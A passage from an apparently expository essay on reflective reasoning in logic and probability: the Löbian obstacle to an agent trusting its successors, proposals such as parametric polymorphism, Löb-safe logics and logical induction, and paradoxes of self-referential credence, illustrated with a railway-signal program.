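To construct such a series, let PA(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let PA(j + 1) be Peano arithmetic plus the statement that PA(j) is consistent. For each n, let U(n) be Peano arithmetic plus the following axiom: if some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and k is the smallest such number, then PA(k − n) is consistent. ZFC is presumably consistent, so there is no such k, and the axiom is true for every n. Yet U(n) proves that U(n + 1) is consistent, by distinguishing two cases:

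- If ZFC is consistent, then so is U(n + 1), because ZFC proves all its axioms.
- If ZFC is inconsistent, there is a smallest k, and a computation shows that it is greater than n. Peano arithmetic can confirm that k is the smallest such number. So U(n + 1) amounts to Peano arithmetic plus "PA(k − n − 1) is consistent", which is the theory PA(k − n). The axiom of U(n) states that this theory is consistent.

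The theories count down from a number that doesn't exist, so they never reach the end.

If U(n + 1) is consistent, the safety claims it proves are true. Suppose it proved "there is never a collision" but a collision occurred at some step of a computable model of the railway. U(n + 1) could also prove by computation that the collision occurs, so it would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of an agent's total future reward can take the same form if later rewards count for less and the environment is computable. "Somebody will press the button at some time" does not have this form, because no failure to press it at a particular time would refute it. So a machine in this chain cannot justify waiting by relying on the consistency of a later machine's reasoning.

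The chain still doesn't let a machine approve a successor exactly like itself, because each successor must use the next theory. A drawback, according to the workshop report, is that such an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

### The same theory for every generation

Parametric polymorphism, another proposal from the 2013 paper, uses the fact that a machine and its successor act at different times. In one version, all machines use a theory V that adds a symbol c, for an unspecified natural number, to Peano arithmetic. For every formula φ(c), V has the axiom "if c > 0 and V proves φ(c), then φ(c − 1)".

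These axioms are true whatever number c stands for. They are vacuously true when c is 0. Suppose everything V proves is true when c is 5. When c is 6, the axioms amount to exactly this assumption, so they are true, and so is everything V proves.

Now suppose each machine runs for one minute before its successor takes over. A machine acts only if V proves that there will be no collision in the next c minutes, and otherwise it turns all signals red for good. When it considers a successor with the same rule, it first checks that the coming minute is safe. If c is greater than 0, the successor will act only if V proves that the c minutes after the changeover are safe. By the axiom, the first c − 1 of those minutes really are safe, which makes c safe minutes including the one already checked. If c is 0, the machine has nothing to prove. So it can approve a successor exactly like itself, and because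 c could be any number, there is never a collision.

The machine also presses the button. To justify waiting, it would have to prove that somebody will press the button later. The successor's proof establishes this only if c > 0, which V does not prove.

But a machine loses one minute of guaranteed safety whenever it relies on a proof it has not checked. Suppose it sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose a setting after a long calculation. It could save time by using the same setting. The copy must have proved that there will be no collision in the next c minutes, but the machine can conclude from this only that the next c − 1 minutes are safe, which is not enough for its rule. The workshop report calls this the imitation problem. It also describes a similar problem for an agent that runs out of memory and writes a theorem in a notebook. A week later the agent reads the entry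 and knows that it once proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true.

An agent has some reason not to imitate itself. If it always accepted its own decisions as safe, a reliable predictor could make it take any action by announcing that it was about to do so, because the agent would infer that the action was safe. The workshop report therefore assumes that the copy reached its decision independently.

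### Löb-safe logics

These proposals leave the agent's knowledge of proofs intact and limit what it can conclude from them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, a 2024 paper by Seth Ahrenbach, instead limits what an agent knows about its own beliefs.

Ahrenbach says that a logic of knowledge or belief "crashes" if it proves Löb's theorem, B(B(φ) → φ) → B(φ), and also rules out contradictory beliefs. As we saw earlier, KD45 crashes because axiom D and Rule N make the agent believe itself consistent, and by Löb's theorem it then believes a contradiction, which axiom D forbids.

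The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, fail as well, and so does a system by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief. Ahrenbach notes that the proof of Löb's theorem needs self-referring sentences, deductive closure, Rule N and positive introspection. Humans can understand self-referring sentences, and game theorists use them to define common knowledge (something is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge). Deductive closure and Rule N belong to all the usual modal logics. So Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection, along with negative introspection for belief, which would bring positive introspection back in this setting.

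An axiom called Reasonable Belief, B(φ) → ¬B(¬K(φ)), takes their place. It states that someone who believes φ does not believe that they don't know φ. A weaker version, Supported Belief, requires only that they don't *know* that they don't know it. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle that people who believe something also believe that they know it, because it would make them overconfident and would restore positive introspection. The resulting logics keep closure for both knowledge and belief, consistent beliefs, Rule N, factivity, and the principle that whoever knows φ believes φ.

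If we drop the principles about knowledge, the remaining principles about belief can all hold together, because they describe an agent we have already constructed, the type 3 reasoner that correctly believes in its own consistency.

When the logics are applied to knowledge, factivity and Rule N still lead to Montague's contradiction about the sentence κ, which is equivalent to ¬K(κ). Montague's argument doesn't use introspection, so giving up introspection can't block it. Ahrenbach uses a possible-worlds model to show that Löb's theorem does not follow from the axioms, but such a model need not contain a sentence like κ.

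Weakening Rule N so that the agent merely *believes* every theorem would not be enough. The logic proves both κ and ¬K(κ), so the agent would believe both, which Reasonable Belief forbids. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* recommends a better repair, which is to keep factivity as a truth about the agent without letting the agent assume it.

Even the part about belief does not help the signal program, because it cannot choose not to know how it finds proofs. That part suits people better, since they have no complete description of their own reasoning.

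### Using a method and endorsing it

Fallenstein and Soares admit that agents that decide everything by formal proof are unrealistic. They expect real machines to use formal logic mainly to reach very high confidence in a piece of code. Real reasoners also don't seem to need a proof that their methods are sound, since mathematicians rely on arithmetic every day without one.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* turns this into an objection. An agent that acts on proofs in a theory must already believe that the theory is sound, or it couldn't be confident in acting on them. This belief is "metalogical", meaning that it is about the theory and is not one of its theorems. According to the objection, Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent the agent from having this belief, and the obstacle disappears.

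But if the signal program approves a successor because of its metalogical belief that T is sound, it is acting on both T and that belief. If the successor acts on T alone, the two are like the first two machines in the three-generation example, and the successor can't approve a machine like itself. If the successor also acts on a metalogical belief, the program must trust T together with that belief, which is more than trusting T. And if the belief has no effect on what the program approves, it can't remove the obstacle. A successor's beliefs don't matter if, like a calculator, it only produces valid proofs in T, but a successor that builds other machines has to approve them on some basis.

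The objection is right, though, that using a method differs from endorsing it. An agent uses T if it acts on the sentences it proves in T, and endorses T if it accepts that everything T proves is true, including what it has not proved yet. Using a method can't always require endorsing it, because the endorsement is another statement, and the agent would need some method to draw conclusions from it. A program that only sets signals can use T without endorsing it. But it needs to endorse T, or find a substitute for endorsement, when it decides whether to leave future decisions to something that uses T.

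The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a substitute that affects only how the agent acts. As the workshop report describes it, the agent acts on φ if it has proved φ, Prov(φ), Prov(Prov(φ)), and so on. It never infers φ from Prov(φ), so Löb's theorem causes no problem. Van Fraassen's believers are similar in that they can infer φ from "I believe φ" without accepting the conditional "if I believe φ, then φ". Weaver's rule solves the notebook problem because the entry lets the agent prove Prov(φ), which is enough for it to act.

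The rule even lets an agent build a simpler successor that acts only on what T proves outright. The agent can prove that in each possible situation T proves the successor's action safe. The successor's action is computable, so T also proves which action it takes. Hence the agent can prove Prov(building the successor is safe), and the rule permits it to build the successor.

A successor with Weaver's own rule is harder to approve. It might act on a sentence with any number of "Prov"s in front of it. The agent can prove that some such number exists but not which one, and its rule requires a definite number. Limiting every agent to a fixed number of "Prov"s would let each approve only successors with a lower limit, so the chain would end as it did with three generations.

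Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes software that can modify itself only with the approval of a small, independent proof checker, called the gate. A person or a language model may submit a change with a proof that it meets a given standard, and the gate admits or refuses it. In Amin's main example, the changes affect how a programming language works, and they must extend its existing behavior without altering it. The gate admits a change that lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) is still 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result.

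If each change preserves a property, any series of changes does too. The designers can see this from outside, so the software doesn't have to prove that the gate is reliable, and the obstacle doesn't arise as long as the gate stays the same. In Amin's system the gate can also change, but only through another gate one level up, so the system always depends on some gate that it has not itself justified.

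Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the requirement of proof. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that self. Their agents weigh probabilities and maximize expected utility. Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

It is easy to show that an agent trusts itself if it chooses its whole plan at the start. For any plan that involves modifying itself, there is another that produces the same behavior without the modification. If only behavior affects the outcome, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. But such an agent violates the Vingean principle, because it has already decided what to do in every situation.

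An agent that makes one decision at a time can have good reason to distrust itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, and by the second it cannot remember its first choice. Choosing green twice earns it $10, choosing red twice earns it $5, and choosing one of each earns it nothing. If it thinks it probably chooses red on the other occasion, it will choose red on this one. It would do better to modify itself so that it chooses green both times.

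Demski and colleagues can exclude such cases by assuming that if a plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that plan's actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. They find this unsatisfying, since the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They therefore try more specific assumptions, including one they call "faith in joint argmax". Roughly, the agent expects that leaving a later choice to a calculation of the best option will turn out at least as well as fixing it now.

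*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends this to agents that cannot exactly predict the result of the later calculation. Any error in the prediction carries over in full to the conclusion, so the agent might still prefer to modify itself for an expected gain no larger than the error. The agent's trust becomes complete only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Even then, an agent with faith in joint argmax endorses a method before seeing the results, and it assumes this faith rather than deriving it from an understanding of why the method works.

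## Degrees of belief instead of outright belief

People hold most of their opinions with less than full confidence. Mary, for example, may be 95 percent sure that the last train leaves at 11:40. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. Thomason's theorem is about agents that either believe a sentence or don't, so one might hope that it doesn't apply to agents with credences.

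We write P(φ) for the agent's credence in φ. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability: logical truths have credence 1, contradictions have credence 0, and P(φ) is the sum of P(φ ∧ ψ) and P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). So P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1, and P(ψ) is at least as high as P(φ) if φ entails ψ.

### A lottery

The simplest way to connect credence with belief is to set a threshold. Suppose Mary believes a sentence exactly when her credence in it is above 0.99, and consider a lottery with 1,000 tickets, one of which will win.

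| Sentence | Mary's credence | Does she believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 10 will lose. | 0.999 | Yes |
| If ticket 10 loses, tickets 1 to 10 all lose. | 0.991 | Yes |
| Tickets 1 to 10 will all lose. | 0.990 | No |

(The conditional is false only if one of tickets 1 to 9 wins, which has probability 0.009.) The last of the three sentences follows from the other two, so Mary's beliefs are not deductively closed, although her credences are coherent. With a large enough lottery, closure fails in the same way for any threshold that is at least one half and less than 1. Small risks add up here as they do in the preface paradox. Thomason's theorem assumes closure, so it doesn't apply to Mary.

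But his proof combines B(δ) → δ only with a theorem of Q, in which Mary's credence is 1. Given Q, the sentences B(δ) → δ, δ and ¬B(δ) are equivalent, so she has the same credence in each. If she has believed soundness for δ, that credence is above 0.99. She then believes δ, so by positive introspection her credence in B(δ) is also above 0.99. Her credences in B(δ) and ¬B(δ) therefore add up to more than 1.98, but coherence requires them to add up to 1.

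So an agent that has coherent credences and is certain of Q can't have both positive introspection and believed soundness, even if its beliefs are not closed. The lottery only changes how the conditions fail: Thomason's agent believes everything, whereas no coherent agent can meet these conditions.

### A sentence that no credence fits

Mary could give up believed soundness for δ, but positive and negative introspection about outright belief were enough on their own to create a problem. The corresponding assumption for credences is that the agent is certain of its own exact credences: if P(φ) = x, then P(P(φ) = x) = 1.

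The diagonal lemma gives a sentence σ for which Q proves

σ ↔ P(σ) < 1/2,

or roughly, "my credence in this sentence is below one half". Suppose an agent is coherent, certain of Q and certain of its own exact credences.

- If its credence in σ is below 1/2, it is certain of this, and therefore certain of σ. Its credence in σ is then 1.
- If its credence in σ is 1/2 or more, it is certain of this, and therefore certain that σ is false. Its credence in σ is then 0.

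Either way there is a contradiction, so no credence in σ is possible. Caie gives this argument in his dissertation with 0.9 in place of one half. He points out that it doesn't require full coherence, since it still works if the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to *at most* 1. It therefore also applies to Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to standard probability that allows the two credences to add up to less than 1.

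The problem can arise without a self-referring sentence. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example of Hilary Greaves's in which Alice hopes for a promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at pretending, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below one half. If Alice knows this and knows her own credences, she is in the same position as the agent considering σ. Treating credence as an operator would not avoid the problem, because her boss's behaviour supplies the equivalence that otherwise comes from the diagonal lemma.

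### Is it rational to be incoherent?

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Caie concluded that we should sometimes give up coherence. He challenged a well-known argument that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth in every possible world. This argument compares the two sets of credences in the same worlds, but whether σ is true depends on which credences the agent adopts. According to Caie, the agent should therefore consider only how accurate any set of credences would be in a world where it has that set.

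The effect is easy to calculate if we measure inaccuracy in a standard way, by squaring the distance between each credence and the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) and adding up the results.

| P(σ) | P(¬σ) | If the agent has these credences, σ is | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
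| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The credences in the last row have the lowest possible inaccuracy, and they are incoherent. The agent is certain that σ is false but keeps a credence of one half in σ, because lowering that credence would make σ true.

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's criterion because, in some cases, an agent that follows it must have negative credences, assign different credences to logically equivalent sentences, or be wrong about its own credences. The criterion's recommendations also depend on how one measures inaccuracy. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Campbell-Moore's 2015 reply to Caie also argues that coherence does not cause the failure of introspection, so giving up coherence would not fix it.

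In a made-up case, the criterion favours rejecting an obvious truth. Suppose Alice's boss can read her mind. If she has credence 0 in "0 = 0", he will lay a thousand coins on a table, all heads up. Otherwise he will toss them in secret. If Alice accepts that 0 = 0, the lowest total inaccuracy she can guarantee is 250, which she gets by having credence one half that each coin landed heads. If she rejects it, she can be right about every coin, and her total inaccuracy is 1. She therefore does better by the criterion if she rejects it, even though the boss's plan only rewards her for a mistake and gives her no evidence against "0 = 0".

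Campbell-Moore suggests that the agent should instead use its current credences to judge how accurate a set of credences is. If we measure accuracy with squared distances, a coherent agent has no reason to change its credences, since it always judges its own to be the most accurate.

Another traditional argument for coherence is that a bookmaker can exploit an incoherent person by offering bets that each seem fair but together guarantee a loss. With σ, a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if σ is true, and a bookmaker who knows Alice's credence in σ trades it with her at a price equal to that credence. If her credence is below one half, σ is true, and he buys the ticket from her. If it is one half or more, σ is false, and he sells her the ticket. She loses at least 50 cents either way. Campbell-Moore concludes that in such cases one should not bet according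 to one's credences.

Other replies change what a credence is. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment, which she represents by a range of credences instead of a single number. She acknowledges that the problem then returns in a new form. For example, someone who suspends judgment about "I am not suspending judgment about this sentence" can see that the sentence is false, and so has no reason to suspend judgment. Bowen responds that the agent's attitude to such sentences should itself be indeterminate.

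Campbell-Moore also has a theory that gives some sentences only a range of probabilities. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* states introspection with a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that the agent has a particular credence, the agent is certain that it does. This version is consistent because Campbell-Moore follows Kripke in allowing paradoxical sentences to be neither true nor false. The drawback is that the agent is no longer certain of "λ or not λ" when λ is the liar sentence.

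### Almost exact self-knowledge

All these replies keep something close to exact self-knowledge. A smaller concession is to let the agent be very slightly uncertain of its own credences. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that this can work. According to an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

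They require that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

This is their reflection principle, which is about what the agent knows of its own credences, unlike the reflection principles for theories discussed earlier. If the agent's credence in rain is 0.7, the agent is certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7.

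The converse, that the agent's credence lies between a and b whenever the agent is certain that it does, can't also hold. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows this with a sentence G that is provably equivalent to P(G) < 1. If both directions held, P(G) would be below 1 exactly when the agent was certain that P(G) < 1. But being certain of that is the same as being certain of G, so P(G) would be below 1 exactly when it was 1, which is impossible. The principle does imply a slightly weaker converse, that if the agent gives any positive credence to a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P(φ) is in that range.

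Under the reflection principle, the agent's credence in σ must be exactly 1/2. We can see this by asking what credence in σ the agent would need, given the credence it has.

| Actual credence in σ | Credence needed with exact self-knowledge | Credence needed with the reflection principle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 0 | Any credence is allowed. |
| Above 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent knows its own credences exactly, its credence in σ never matches the one it needs. Under the reflection principle, the two match at 1/2. The principle makes the agent certain only that its credence lies in intervals with 1/2 strictly inside them. Every such interval includes values on both sides of 1/2, so the agent need not be certain which side its credence is on. It has credence 1/2 that its credence in σ is slightly below 1/2. In fact its credence is not below 1/2, so σ is false. *Reflection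 in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, gives a similar answer for a threshold of 30 percent, where the agent thinks there is about a 30 percent chance that its credence is a tiny bit under 0.3.

Proving the principle consistent requires finding credences for all sentences at once that satisfy it. The proof pairs each coherent assignment of credences with the set of coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b about it. This set is never empty, it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and the pairing has no gaps of the kind that exact self-knowledge has at 1/2. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some assignment therefore belongs to its own set, which means that it satisfies the principle.

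We can now return to belief as credence above a threshold, say 0.9. Suppose an agent obeys the reflection principle.

- If its credence in φ is above 0.9, it is certain that it believes φ. Positive introspection therefore holds without exception.
- If its credence in φ is below 0.9, it is certain that it does not believe φ, so it is also certain of B(φ) → φ.
- If its credence in φ is exactly 0.9, it does not believe φ but may fail to believe that it doesn't.

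Negative introspection and believed soundness can therefore fail only for sentences exactly at the threshold. One of these is the sentence δ, which Q proves equivalent to ¬B(δ). The agent's credence in δ is 0.9, so it doesn't believe δ, and δ is true. An agent with credences can fall short of believed soundness for δ by an arbitrarily small amount, whereas an agent with outright beliefs either has it or lacks it. This seems to me the main advantage of degrees of belief here.

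### What the reflective agent can't believe

As a result, the agent has some odd views about numbers. The agent is certain that P(σ) differs from 1/2 by less than one in a thousand, less than one in a million, and so on, yet it has credence 1/2 that P(σ) is less than 1/2. This is possible only if it gives some credence to interpretations of arithmetic with additional "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2, and so on, which allow a positive difference smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that a coherent agent that obeys the principle gives credence *only* to such non-standard interpretations.

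Such an agent also can't think that it obeys the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that it gives credence 0 to the claim that it is coherent and reflective. A short argument for this uses the sentence G, which is equivalent to P(G) < 1. Let R be the claim that the agent's credences obey the principle and are coherent, which here includes being certain of everything provable in arithmetic. Suppose the agent obeys the principle and has credence 0.01 in R.

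1. R implies P(G) = 1. If P(G) were less than 1, an agent as R describes would be certain of this and therefore certain of G.
2. So R implies that G is false. Since the agent has credence 0.01 in R, its credence in G is at most 0.99.
3. Since this is less than 1, the agent is certain that P(G) < 1, and therefore certain of G. This contradicts step 2.

The same argument works for any positive credence in R. The post also reports that some coherent credences assign R probability 1 but violate the principle. So an agent can obey the principle or believe that it does, but not both. This is stricter than the result for outright belief, where a type 4 reasoner could remain undecided about its own consistency.

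The existence proof gives no method for computing the credences, and Yudkowsky says in his announcement that the result does not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes up Christiano's question of whether credences can be reflective about a formula that defines them. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce guesses that converge to each credence, though we may never know how close a given guess is.

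### Credences that improve with time

A reasoner with coherent credences is as idealized as Thomason's believer, because it assigns credence 1 to every logical truth at once. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) drops this idealization. It describes a *logical inductor*, a reasoner that revises its credences every day while a slow process of deduction lists the theorems of a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic.

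Garrabrant and colleagues treat the credence in φ as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. A trader exploits the reasoner if, given what has been deduced so far, the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit. Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying at 49.999 cents to selling at 50. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor by simulating a market of traders and setting prices with another fixed-point theorem.

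Let Pₙ(φ) be the inductor's credence in φ on day n. A list of sentences is efficiently computable if a program can write down its nth member in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The theorem on paradoxical sentences is this:

- **Paradox resistance.** Let p be a rational number strictly between 0 and 1, and let χ₁, χ₂, … be an efficiently computable list of sentences such that the theory proves χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < p for every n. Then Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p.

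The inductor's credence on day n in "my credence in this sentence on day n is below one half" approaches 1/2 as n grows. The credence serves as the price of a ticket on the sentence, so traders would buy if it were clearly lower than 1/2 and sell if it were clearly higher. The uncertainty about these dated versions of σ doesn't last, because each credence is a rational number, and once day n is over, anyone with enough computing time can check whether it was below 1/2.

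The inductor also has approximate introspection. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be an efficiently computable list of sentences, and let aₙ and bₙ be bounds computed efficiently and continuously from the credences so far. For every efficiently computable list of positive rational margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are positive errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that for every n:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the inductor's credence on day n in "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
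- if Pₙ(φₙ) does not lie between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, that credence is below εₙ.

### Confidence in consistency

Although Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, a logical inductor based on it can become confident of something close to that.

- **Belief in finitistic consistency.** Let f be any computable function. As n grows, Pₙ("no proof of ⊥ in the theory has f(n) or fewer symbols") converges to 1.
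- **Belief in the consistency of a stronger theory.** The same holds for proofs in any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.
- **Disbelief in inconsistent theories.** For an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories T₁, T₂, …, each with axioms that a program can list, Pₙ("Tₙ is inconsistent") converges to 1.

Peano arithmetic already proves each particular statement about proofs of limited length, because all of those proofs can be checked. But f can grow so fast that nobody could finish checking by day n, and the inductor still becomes confident. A reasoner that presumed every theory consistent until proven otherwise could also be confident, but it would keep trusting an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction. The inductor learns to distrust inconsistent theories long before that.

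Its credence in the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" does not converge to 1, however.

- **Non-dogmatism.** If the theory does not prove φ, the limit of Pₙ(φ) is less than 1. If the theory does not prove ¬φ, the limit is greater than 0.

Peano arithmetic proves neither its consistency nor its inconsistency (assuming that it proves only truths), so the inductor's credence in its consistency converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If the credence converged to 1, a trader with $1 could exploit the inductor by buying tickets that pay if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The trader would buy one ticket for 50 cents when the price is below that, another for 25 cents when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. As the price fell toward 0, the trader could collect any number of tickets for less than $1 in total, and deduction would never rule out that they will all pay.

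We can also make the inductor assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning its credences on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. When ψ is the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new inductor is certain of ψ but can't become certain that the enlarged theory is consistent. The mathematician who keeps adding reflection principles to her axioms is in the same position.

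### Trust in later credences

The signal program could not accept "if my successor proves that this setting is safe, then it is safe". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, also begins its discussion of self-trust with the deductive version. The corresponding thought for credences is "if I will later be 95 percent confident of φ, then φ is at least 95 percent likely".

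Let f be a function that assigns each day n a later day f(n), and suppose a program can compute f(n) in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of f(n). Let φ₁, φ₂, … again be an efficiently computable list of sentences. On day n, the inductor has an expectation Eₙ for any quantity between 0 and 1, including its own later credences.

- **No expected net update.** The difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the expectation, on day n, of the inductor's credence in φₙ on day f(n) converges to 0.

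In other words, the inductor learns not to think "I doubt this now, but I expect to be convinced of it tomorrow".

The self-trust theorem also uses rational probabilities pₙ, computed efficiently and continuously from the credences so far, and an efficiently computable list of positive rational margins δₙ. The weight wₙ is 0 if the credence in φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, is 1 if that credence is at least pₙ + δₙ, and rises steadily in between. Let tₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.

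- **Self-trust.** Eₙ(tₙ × wₙ) is at least pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ), except for a shortfall that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

If Eₙ(wₙ) is not too close to 0, we can divide by it. Roughly, the inductor's credence in φₙ, conditional on its later credence being above pₙ, is then at least pₙ. This holds even if its current credence in φₙ is low.

The gradual weight is essential because a theorem about self-trust with a sharp cutoff would be wrong. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "my credence in φₙ on day f(n) will be below one half". If the inductor supposes that its later credence will be one half or more, it should conclude that φₙ is false, however confident of φₙ it will be by then. With the gradual weight, later credences barely above one half hardly count. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes this as giving the inductor only limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

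The main weakness of these theorems for an agent that must act on a particular day is that they are about the long run. A logical inductor remains one even if its credences are changed on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set its credence in every sentence to 0 on day 23, and all the theorems would still hold. If the signal program used an inductor to judge its successor, it would eventually have good reason to trust the inductor's later credences, but the theorems would not establish whether it had such reason by the time it had to set tonight's signals.
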